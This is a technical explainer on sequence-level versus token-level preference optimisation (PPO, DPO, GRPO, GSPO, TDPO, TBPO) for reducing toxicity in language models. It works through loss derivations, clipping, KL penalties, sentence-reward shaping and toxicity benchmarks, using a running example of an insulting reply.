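# Sequence-level and token-level preference optimisation for safe text generation

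## Tokens, sequences, rewards and the four places where the level is chosen

Preference optimisation further trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, or that score highly on an automatic measure used in place of human judgement. In safe text generation, the preferred responses are free of insults, threats and other abuse. The automatic measure is often a toxicity classifier, a program that scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely readers are to judge it rude, abusive or hateful. Researchers call a method sequence-level if it treats a response as one unit, and token-level if it treats each word or word fragment separately. These labels are loose because the choice arises in four places within a single training method and can differ between them.

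### How a response gets its probability

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a prompt x, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y is therefore a product with one factor per token, each factor conditional on everything before it:

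π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of the response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is their product, 0.01, and its log-probability is the sum of their logs, about −4.6. Programmers prefer the sum because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to represent, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of his course on language model post-training.

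The sum also limits what "sequence-level" can mean. Training follows the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters, and the gradient of a response's log-probability is also a sum over tokens. A response can become less likely only if at least one of its tokens becomes less likely. Every method therefore adjusts token probabilities, and the methods differ in how they set the size of each adjustment. Lambert calls most current practice mixed because it assigns one reward per response but computes gradients per token.

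### Training from a score and training from pairs

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how to improve behaviour through trial and reward. The policy is the language model in training, which gives a probability distribution over the next token given the text so far. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode ends at the end token or at a length limit. The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting model. A reward is a number that measures how good a piece of text is. In the paper's detoxification experiments, it is 1 minus the toxicity score of the response. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or a classifier has labelled as better.

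In reinforcement learning from a score, the policy generates responses, a reward function scores them, and an update raises the probability of responses that beat a baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, applied this to a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Their own toxicity classifier supplied a reward after the last word of each continuation, and the baseline was the reward for the continuation the same model wrote by always choosing its most likely token. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of this kind, takes several update steps on each batch of samples. After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO corrects for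 this with the importance ratio, which is the probability of a sampled token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. PPO also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to move it further once it has passed a set range.

Training on scores for whole sequences is older than large language models. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained recurrent networks, then the usual text generators, directly on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap between an output and a human-written translation or summary. Faal and colleagues cite work on these two metrics as precedent for their own method, which uses a toxicity classifier instead of word overlap.

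A policy trained on nothing but a score can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from the policy. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where β sets the price of drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give three reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, it preserves variety, and it prevents collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. It does nothing for safety by itself. An insult that the reference model would have written just as readily adds nothing to the penalty.

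Learning from pairs replaces the score with a comparison. The Bradley–Terry model, which is commonly assumed, gives each response a hidden quality and treats the chance of one beating another as a logistic function of the difference, so a response whose quality is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning. Older pipelines fitted a reward model to the pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips both steps and adjusts the policy to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference model. It works on a fixed set of pairs and generates no text during training. When a toxicity classifier supplies the labels, the size of the difference between scores is lost, so scores of 0.70 and 0.10 produce the same label as 0.12 and 0.10.

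### Four choices of level

Suppose a policy answers a neighbour's complaint about noise in four sentences of 20 tokens each. The third sentence insults the neighbour and the others are polite. A classifier gives the full reply a toxicity score of 0.70, an invented but plausible figure.

The whole reply can be scored at once, giving a single reward of 0.30. Wu and colleagues also scored each sentence by running the classifier again after it and subtracting the new toxicity score from the previous one. If the toxicity scores after each sentence are 0.05, 0.05, 0.75 and 0.70, the four rewards are −0.05, 0, −0.70 and +0.05. They add up to −0.70, which is the whole-reply reward minus a constant of 1. Apart from that constant, this form of sentence scoring keeps the total reward the same and only changes how it is distributed across the reply.

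*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) studies reward models that give even finer scores, one for each candidate next token, while a language model is generating, without retraining the language model. The reward models learn these token scores from labels for whole texts. Training cuts each labelled text off after each token in turn and uses the full text's label as the target for every resulting fragment, with more weight on longer fragments. The polite opening of the reply to the neighbour would therefore get the same toxic label as the insult.

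A method can spread one score over the tokens in different ways, so assigning credit is a separate choice from scoring. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, every token is weighted by the total reward, whatever it contributed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also gives every token in a response the same weight, but uses a better baseline. It samples several responses to one prompt and computes each response's weight, called its advantage, by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If three other replies to the neighbour earn 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, the insulting one has an advantage of −1.73, and so does each of its 80 tokens, including the 60 polite ones. Polite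 tokens also appear in replies that score well, so the updates to them tend to cancel while the updates to the insult do not, but this cancellation requires many samples.

PPO uses a second network, the value model, to estimate the expected reward from the text so far. If the estimate stays at 0.90 until the insulting word and falls to 0.30 there, that word gets an advantage of −0.60, and the polite sentence after it gets zero. Earlier tokens share some of the penalty, because PPO commonly also counts later changes in the estimate, discounted by a factor of about 0.95 per token. A token 20 places before the insult still receives 36% of the penalty. This method requires an accurate value model, and *DeepSeekMath* does without one partly because it is difficult to train when only the last token is scored.

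Once updates have begun, it matters whether clipping applies to single tokens or whole responses. PPO and GRPO clip each token's ratio separately, often at 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose an update has halved the probability of the one insulting word and left the other 79 tokens unchanged. The word's ratio is 0.5, which is outside the range, so GRPO stops pushing it down for the rest of the batch but keeps pushing down the other 79. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents GSPO, which keeps GRPO's advantages but computes one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. In this example it is about 0.991. GSPO's clipping range is narrower to match, extending 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it in the paper's experiments, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO. The reply falls outside that range, so GSPO excludes all 80 tokens from the update.

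Zheng and colleagues justify the design with the principle that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". *ESPO* (2025), a later proposal, notes that the design makes it hard to attribute the score to particular positions, because all tokens share one ratio and one advantage. DPO has no clipping because its loss compares the policy with the reference model on a fixed set of pairs and contains no importance ratio.

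Drift from the reference model can be penalised per token or over the whole response, and the choice affects the gradient even though the total divergence is the same. The KL divergence between two distributions over responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. This is the chain rule, which *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) proves for models of this type. Programs therefore usually estimate the response-level figure by adding up token-level estimates, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes. To see how the gradients differ, suppose the policy has become more likely than the reference model to write the insult, but exactly as likely to write the word "Frankly" that leads into it. A token-level penalty has no effect on "Frankly", whereas a response-level penalty counts the later drift against it, since *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that such a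 penalty weights each token by the summed log-ratios from that token onward. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, conclude that token-level losses give at most part of the gradient of the response-level divergence.

Which of these effects occurs depends on where the algorithm applies the penalty. PPO subtracts it from the reward at each token, and earlier tokens are credited with later rewards, so they are also penalised for later drift. GRPO adds it to the loss, where each token is penalised only for its own drift.

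The four methods in their usual forms combine the choices as follows.

| Method | Scoring | Credit | Clipping | Drift from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | whole response | token, through the value model | token | token penalties inside the reward |
| DPO | whole response, in pairs | whole response | none | log-ratio of the whole response, inside the loss |
| GRPO | whole response | whole response | token | token penalties added to the loss |
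| GSPO | whole response | whole response | whole response | left open: Zheng and colleagues omit the term from their formulas |

All four methods score whole responses by default and differ only in later steps. The defaults are easy to change. Wu and colleagues ran PPO with sentence rewards, *DeepSeekMath* includes a GRPO variant with a reward after each reasoning step, and Zheng and colleagues define a version of GSPO that allows a separate advantage for each token while keeping one ratio per response. Comparing GRPO with GSPO, for example, therefore tests clipping and gives little evidence about whether a toxicity classifier should score sentences or whole replies.

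### RealToxicityPrompts and its measures

Most detoxification experiments use the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took sentences from a large collection of English web pages linked from Reddit and scored them with Perspective API, a widely used online toxicity classifier. Toxic sentences are rare in ordinary text, so the researchers drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were themselves toxic by the usual threshold of 0.5.

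Toxicity in the two halves was almost uncorrelated (coefficient −0.08). Gehman and colleagues infer that toxicity usually appears in only one half of a sentence. The finding concerns human web text, but it is consistent with the case of a single toxic passage in otherwise harmless text, where the unit of credit should matter most.

To test a model, they sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Average maximum toxicity, also called expected maximum toxicity, is the highest score among a prompt's samples, averaged over prompts. The probability of a toxic sample is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2 scored 0.75 and 0.88 on these measures for toxic prompts, and 0.51 and 0.48 for harmless ones. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual benchmark with a similar design, adds the plain average over all samples. The three measures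 can differ widely for the same output. The four replies to the neighbour have toxicities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so their maximum is 0.70 and the prompt counts as having a toxic sample, but their average is 0.225.

Maximum toxicity also rises with the number of samples. Without a prompt, GPT-2 had an expected maximum of 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100. Wu and colleagues took the maximum over 4 samples, and the untrained GPT-2 large model scored 0.192 with their settings. Average maximum toxicity can be compared within a study but seldom between studies.

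A model can easily achieve low toxicity by producing bad text, so most papers also report perplexity and n-gram diversity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under another language model. For example, the three-token response with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has a perplexity of 4.6. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and Wu and colleagues use perplexity under GPT-2 XL as a proxy for fluency. N-gram diversity is the proportion of two-word or three-word strings in the output that are distinct, and it falls when a policy repeats itself.

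### Fluency, coherence and consistency

A text is fluent if its sentences are natural and grammatical. It is coherent if the sentences belong together, stay on the subject and do not contradict one another. It is consistent if it agrees with something outside itself, such as a source text, the meaning of the original it rewrites, or other responses to the same question. When Wu and colleagues collected human feedback on long answers, annotators marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of an answer as one kind of error and facts that the supplied passages did not support as another.

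Perplexity roughly tracks fluency, but it penalises unusual but correct wording and can favour repetition, since a phrase that has just occurred is easy to predict. It measures coherence poorly because it averages over tokens. A contradiction may lower the probability of only a single word, and in an 80-token response with a perplexity of 10, making one token fifty times less probable raises the perplexity only to about 10.5. Perplexity does not measure consistency, because the calculation does not compare the response with a source, an original or another response. If training replaced the insult to the neighbour with a courteous promise that contradicts the next sentence, toxicity would fall and perplexity would hardly change, but the reply would still be bad.

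## Mathematical results on sequence-level and token-level objectives

Mathematical analysis of these methods can determine how much weight an update puts on each token and whether scoring smaller pieces of text changes which policy is best.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the objective of the last section, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt x, this is a sum over every possible response y:

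Σ π(y | x) × [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Now define a second distribution by reweighting the reference model,

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this definition for r and substituting the result turns the objective into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π\* is the best policy. It multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. In the example of the neighbour's complaint, the insulting reply has a reward of 0.30 and one of the polite replies has a reward of 0.90. At β = 0.1, π\* multiplies the odds of the polite reply over the insulting one by e⁶, or about 403, but at β = 1 the factor is only 1.8.

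Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by writing the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Write y⁺ for the preferred response, y⁻ for the rejected one, and ℓ(y) for the log-ratio log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) of the policy in training. The DPO loss for a pair is then

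loss = −log σ(m), with margin m = β × [ ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻) ]

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) is the logistic function.

### Equal coefficients and shared openings

The gradient of this loss is

−β σ(−m) × [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the factor β σ(−m) multiplies every token's term in both responses. An update therefore applies the same weight to every token, pushing log-probabilities up in the preferred response and down in the rejected one.

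If β = 0.1 and the summed log-ratios are +2 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The logistic function of −0.3 is about 0.426, and multiplying it by β gives a coefficient of about 0.043. If the rejected response is the 80-token insulting reply, the tokens in the insult and the 60 polite tokens in the other sentences all get −0.043. The coefficient was 0.05 at the start of training, when the margin was zero, and it approaches zero as the margin grows.

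Tokens with equal coefficients can receive updates of different sizes. The gradient on a token's logit (its score before normalisation) is the coefficient times one minus the token's probability, so it is 1% of the coefficient for a token with a probability of 99% and 90% of the coefficient for a token with a probability of 10%. This difference depends on how predictable a token is, which is not the same as how abusive it is.

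The pair itself can help locate the insult. If both replies open with the same two sentences, those 40 tokens have identical log-probabilities in y⁺ and y⁻, so they drop out of the margin and the gradient, and training acts only from the point where the replies diverge. An identical fourth sentence would not drop out, because its probabilities depend on the text before it. The update would make the polite closing more likely after a polite third sentence and less likely after an insult. A dataset of minimally edited pairs thus carries more information about individual tokens than one of independently written pairs, even though the labels in both apply to whole responses.

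The loss also depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the preferred response and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 and the same coefficient as +2 and −1, although the preferred response now has only 37% of its original probability. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) explains why such declines are common. The average log-ratio over text from the reference model equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative as soon as the policy has changed. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and these responses must then become less likely on average as DPO moves the policy away from the reference model. The lost probability goes to text outside the pairs, which the toxicity classifier that labelled the pairs may never have scored.

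### DPO as an implicit token-level reward

*From r to Q* also derives the DPO loss a second way, with single tokens as the actions. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text with a added. Let V\*(s) be the best reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can expect from s onward. The optimal policy then satisfies

β log( π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

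The left side is the implicit reward of the token. It is positive when the token's reward plus the value V\* of the text after it exceeds the value of the text before it. Summing over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which yields exactly the loss above.

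The researchers tested this interpretation on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DPO on preferences between whole summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one, and computed the implicit reward of each token. The rewards of the altered tokens stood out, while those of the other tokens stayed similar. This is a qualitative result about factual errors in a few examples, and the researchers call for larger studies.

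The result is compatible with equal coefficients, because a coefficient describes one update, while an implicit reward describes the total effect of many. Suppose the insulting reply's log-ratio of −1 is the sum of −3 on the insult and +2 across the other tokens. The insult then has an implicit reward of −0.3, yet the next update on this pair still pushes down the log-probability of every token in the reply with the same coefficient, 0.043. Earlier updates lowered the insult's probability more because it appeared mainly in rejected replies, while polite words appeared in both chosen and rejected ones.

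Labels for whole responses would be sufficient with unlimited comparisons, because a probability distribution over whole responses determines every next-token probability. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) also prove that DPO can represent the optimal policy for any token-level reward. But many ways of assigning credit to tokens fit a limited dataset equally well. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that how close the learned credit comes to the true credit depends on the data.

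### What TDPO, TIS-DPO and TBPO change

TDPO, a token-level form of DPO from 2024, begins with a separate objective at each point in the text. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, restate it as the expected advantage of the next token minus β times the KL divergence at that point. The advantage here is how much better the token is than the reference model's average choice, if the reference model writes the rest. At the optimum, the advantage of token a after text s is

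β log( π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + β KL( π_ref(· | s) ‖ π\*(· | s) )

Summing this over each response and applying the Bradley–Terry model to the totals gives the DPO margin plus a correction, β × [ K(y⁺) − K(y⁻) ], where K(y) is the sum of the KL divergences along a response. K depends on the whole next-token distribution at each position, so TDPO's loss also reflects drift towards words that neither response contains, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the tokens in the pair. If K is 1.5 along the preferred response and 3.5 along the rejected one, the margin in the worked example falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The log-ratios of the tokens in the pair still share one coefficient.

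TIS-DPO removes that equality through token-level importance sampling, which gives each token's log-ratio its own estimated weight. At the same margin of 0.3, a weight of 5 on the insulting word and 1 elsewhere would give coefficients of about −0.21 and −0.043. How well the method works therefore depends on how accurate the estimated weights are.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that both methods still assume a sequence-level preference model and merely redistribute its signal. As a description of the formulas this is accurate: in both, one logistic function takes a sum over the whole response. Their own method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), has one comparison per position. The probability that the t-th token of the preferred response beats the t-th token of the rejected one is

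σ( S(s⁺, a⁺) − S(s⁻, a⁻) )

where each token is judged after its own preceding text. In TBPO-Q the score S is the expected reward if the reference model continues after the token. In TBPO-A it is the token's advantage.

The two tokens that TBPO compares at each position usually follow different texts, so terms that depend only on the preceding text no longer cancel as Z(x) does in DPO. TBPO includes a correction for these terms. If the preferred response was already better before position t, the correction attributes that advantage to the earlier text and reduces the update for the current token. TBPO-Q estimates the correction with a small added network, and TBPO-A estimates it from the KL divergences at the two positions. The loss is an average over positions, and its form comes from a family of measures called Bregman divergences, which includes DPO's logistic loss. In the logistic case,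 each position has its own margin and coefficient. At β = 0.1, a position with a margin of 0.3 has a coefficient proportional to 0.043, and one with a margin of 2 has a coefficient proportional to 0.012.

TBPO assumes token-level preferences, since people or classifiers still label only whole responses. Nguyen and colleagues define the probability that one response beats another as the product of the probabilities at each position. Two equally good three-token responses therefore each have a one-in-eight chance of beating the other, and these chances add up to 1/4 instead of 1. The product is the probability of winning at every position, which is much harder than being the better response overall. Nguyen and colleagues call TBPO a surrogate and warn that a naive decomposition could favour tokens that are plausible locally but poor for the response as a whole.

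Pairing by position can also omit harmful text from the loss in safety training, because the average runs only to the end of the shorter response. If the preferred reply to the neighbour has 40 tokens and the insult in the rejected one begins at token 41, the loss excludes the insult, whereas DPO's loss would include it.

TDPO and TBPO also have a different optimum from DPO, because their scores assume that the reference model finishes the text. Suppose the reference model follows "Frankly" half the time with an insulting reply with a reward of 0.30 and half the time with a polite one with a reward of 0.90, while "Thanks" always leads to a reply with a reward of 0.80. Under the token-level objective, the value of "Frankly" is the average, 0.60, and at β = 0.1 its odds against "Thanks" fall by a factor of 7.4. Under DPO, its value is 0.83 because the optimal policy avoids the insult later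 on, and its odds rise by a factor of 1.36. The token-level objective's caution about risky openings is useful if training never fully removes the insults that follow them, but otherwise it suppresses some harmless text.

### Sentence rewards that telescope

The sentence reward in Wu and colleagues' detoxification experiment, the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence, changes less than it seems to. Let c₀ be the toxicity score before the response begins and c₁, c₂, …, c_K the cumulative scores after each sentence. The reward for sentence k is c_(k−1) − c_k, and the sum over the response is

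(c₀ − c₁) + (c₁ − c₂) + … + (c_(K−1) − c_K) = c₀ − c_K

Each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel in the sum. If the scores are 0.05, 0.60 and 0.40 from a start of 0, the token rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.20, which add up to −0.40. The reward for the whole response is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, which is exactly 1 more than that sum. The difference is the same for every response with the same starting score, so both rewards rank policies the same way, even when training subtracts a KL penalty.

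This is a case of potential-based shaping. As Rafailov and colleagues recount in the 2024 paper, Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step does not change the optimal policy. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. Here it is minus the toxicity of the text so far, and zero for a finished response. The implicit token reward in DPO has the same structure, with V\* as the potential.

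Sentence rewards do change how the model learns. Without a baseline, a whole-response reward of 0.60 credits all three sentences equally. With sentence rewards, each sentence can be credited with the rewards from that point on, which are −0.40, −0.35 and +0.20, so the second sentence no longer lowers the credit given to the softening third. The advantage does not change if the value model is exact, because shaping shifts the expected reward of every possible next token by the same amount. Sentence rewards can therefore help PPO only to the extent that its estimates are inaccurate, as they often are early in training.

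Small changes to the setup can break the guarantee. With a discount of 0.9 per sentence, the example sums to −0.383. A response that scores 0.40 from the first sentence onward gets −0.40, and one that stays at 0 until it jumps to 0.40 in its last sentence gets −0.324. All three end equally toxic, but discounting gives the highest total to the one that puts the abuse last. Multiplying the new potential by the discount factor restores the guarantee. Rewarding drops in toxicity without a matching penalty for rises would be worse, because the policy could earn the reward by insulting the reader and then softening the insult.

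Rewarding each sentence with its current score, rather than the change, fails for a similar reason. The example would then receive a total reward of 0.95 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.95. A two-sentence reply with toxicities of 0.05 and 0.10 would receive 1.85, although it ends with a quarter of the toxicity. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general version of this contrast. Researchers often create step rewards by completing a text several times from each intermediate point and scoring the results. Using the advantage, which is a change in expected outcome, as the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but using the expected outcome itself at every step can produce a suboptimal policy.

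### The GRPO and GSPO objectives

GRPO and GSPO sample G responses to a prompt and give response i the advantage A_i described in the last section. They differ in the importance ratio. GRPO computes one for each token, w_(i,t), and maximises the average of

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min[ w_(i,t) A_i , clip(w_(i,t), 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A_i ]

where |y_i| is the length of the response in tokens and clip() replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. GSPO maximises the average of

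(1/G) Σ_i min[ s_i A_i , clip(s_i, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) A_i ], with s_i = ( π(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1/|y_i|)

The exponent makes s_i the geometric mean of the token ratios. Zheng and colleagues include it because, without it, a few tokens could change the ratio greatly and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

If a response has four tokens with ratios 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, the product of the ratios is 1.08, and its fourth root is about 1.019. The clipping ranges are again 0.8 to 1.27 for GRPO and 0.9997 to 1.0004 for GSPO. Because the formulas take a minimum, clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio has left the clipping range in the direction that the advantage favours.

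| Sign of the advantage | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (raise the response) | drops the token at 1.5 and keeps the other three | drops all four tokens |
| Negative (lower the response) | keeps all four, with weights 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8 | keeps all four, each with weight 1.019 |

The token at 0.8 lies exactly on GRPO's lower limit, so any further fall would exclude it when the advantage is negative.

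These ranges suit the long responses the researchers tuned them for. An upper limit of 1.0004 allows the probability of a 1,000-token response to rise by about 49% before clipping. The probability of a 20-token continuation, the usual length in detoxification experiments, could rise by only 0.8%. GSPO would probably need a wider range for texts this short.

GRPO divides each response's summed token terms by the response's length, so each token in a longer response gets less weight. If a 10-token insult and an 80-token insult have the same advantage, each token in the shorter one gets eight times the weight. GSPO's gradient includes the same division by length.

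GSPO-token, the variant with a separate advantage for each token, replaces s_i with s_i × π(y_t) / π(y_t), where training treats s_i and the denominator as constants. The fraction equals 1, so the value is unchanged, but the gradient flows through each token separately. If all advantages in a response are equal, the variant is identical to GSPO. The telescoping sentence rewards could make the advantages unequal, and clipping would then depend on the sign of each token's advantage. At a ratio of 1.019, GSPO-token would remove the gradient from tokens with positive advantages but keep lowering the probability of those with negative ones.

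### The dispute over the importance ratio

Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by weighting each sample with the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Zheng and colleagues point out that this works by averaging over many samples, whereas GRPO has only one sampled token for each next-token distribution. They argue that the token weights therefore add noise without correcting for the difference between the distributions, that this noise accumulates over long responses, and that clipping makes it worse. They report that GRPO training sometimes collapsed irreversibly.

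Averaging reduces noise. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 1,000 tokens, the raw ratio of the response would typically be off by a factor of about 24, but the geometric mean by only 0.3%. However, the importance-sampling identity is exact only with the raw ratio. In the four-token example, the correct weight for the whole response is 1.08, but GSPO uses 1.019.

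The argument about single samples is also incomplete, because token-level noise can average out over the many positions in a batch. A more basic problem is that a token's own ratio leaves out the change in the preceding text's probability. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that an exact correction must include this change. In the example, the text before the third token has become 1.35 times as likely (1.5 × 0.9), but GRPO weights the token by 1.0.

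GSPO's ratio may matter more as a criterion for clipping than as a weight. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared two versions of GSPO on mathematics problems, one with the weight and one without. Both kept the sequence-level clipping, and their learning curves mostly overlapped. The researchers call the test preliminary. The result is plausible because the clipping limits given above are so close to 1 that most of the weights that remain after clipping should also be close to 1.

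Like *ESPO*, *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that one ratio per response hides which token mattered. It adds that GSPO often needs conservative clipping, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO does not distinguish between the segments of a reasoning trace. These objections are weaker as points about credit than as points about clipping, because GRPO also gives every token the same advantage. A token ratio of 1.5 shows that the policy has moved a lot on that token, but it is not evidence that the token was toxic. On clipping, *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* notes that GSPO discards well-behaved tokens along with the rest of a clipped response, and that large local changes can average out. For example, token ratios of 2 and 0.5 have a geometric mean of 1, so GSPO would register no drift.

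The team behind GSPO, at Alibaba's Qwen group, later gave a more favourable account of token-level objectives. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as 1 + δ_t. The ratio of the whole response is the product of these terms. If every δ_t is small, the products of two or more δs are negligible, so

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

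The gradient of the right-hand side is a sum of per-token terms. It equals the gradient of a token-level objective in which each token's ratio multiplies the reward of the whole response. Improving the token-level objective therefore improves the sequence-level one, provided the current policy is close to the one that produced the samples.

In the example, the approximation gives 1.20 instead of 1.08, an error of 0.12. If every ratio were ten times closer to 1, the exact product would be 1.0187 and the approximation 1.02, an error about ninety times smaller. The error also grows with length. With 1,000 tokens at a ratio of 1.001 each, the exact ratio is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2, while with 20 such tokens the two differ by about 0.02%. There is therefore little theoretical reason to expect token-level ratios to cause trouble for short continuations and small updates.

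The later paper names two sources of distance between the policies. One is staleness, which grows with each update on the same batch. The other is a numerical mismatch, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Both are worse in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In the GSPO paper, a single update changed about 10% of the parameter groups that a 48-layer model activated for the same response. The strongest reports of GRPO's instability concern mixture-of-experts models, so they may not apply to the small dense models common in detoxification research. The analysis also does not cover methods with a value model, such as PPO, and its token-level objective lacks GRPO's division by length.

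### Whether whole-response feedback is harder to learn from

Feedback on each step seems to contain more information than a single score at the end. Jia and colleagues ask how many more examples a learner needs when it sees only the final score. They assume a fixed dataset of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and a total reward that is the sum of unseen step rewards. The learner first looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the observed totals. It then uses this function to fill in the missing step rewards and runs any standard algorithm. With high probability, the error in its estimate of a policy's reward is at most a constant times

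H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, n the number of trajectories, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted risk of failure. C measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which the policy visits any combination of state and action more often than the policy that collected the data. Methods with step-by-step feedback need data in proportion to a similar coverage term, so seeing only totals costs at most a polynomial factor in H. Jia and colleagues infer that any gap observed in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

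The difficult part of the proof is ruling out errors that cancel. A learned function might overrate the first half of a trajectory by 0.3 and underrate the second half by 0.3. Its totals would be right on the data but wrong for a policy that combines the halves differently. If many paths pass through the same state, the data contain many combinations of first and second halves, so large errors in either half would cause errors in the totals.

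Language models lack this property when each action is a single token, because the state is the entire text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO that coverage of states and actions then essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories, which can be exponentially worse. If a policy makes each of 80 tokens 10% more likely than the data-collecting policy did, C is about 2,050, and the bound requires 2,050 times as much data as it would with perfect coverage. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little for either kind of feedback. A KL penalty limits how much more likely the optimal policy can make a response than the reference model does. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most e^(1/β), whatever the response's length. At β = 0.1 that limit is about 22,000.

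The results differ when the learner must collect its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores when a related measure of coverage is small. It also constructs a problem with only two steps in which learning from final scores requires a number of samples exponential in d, the number of features on which the reward depends. With step rewards, known methods need only about d² / ε² samples to come within ε of the best policy. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail completely, because the learner may get stuck where it gathers no informative data.

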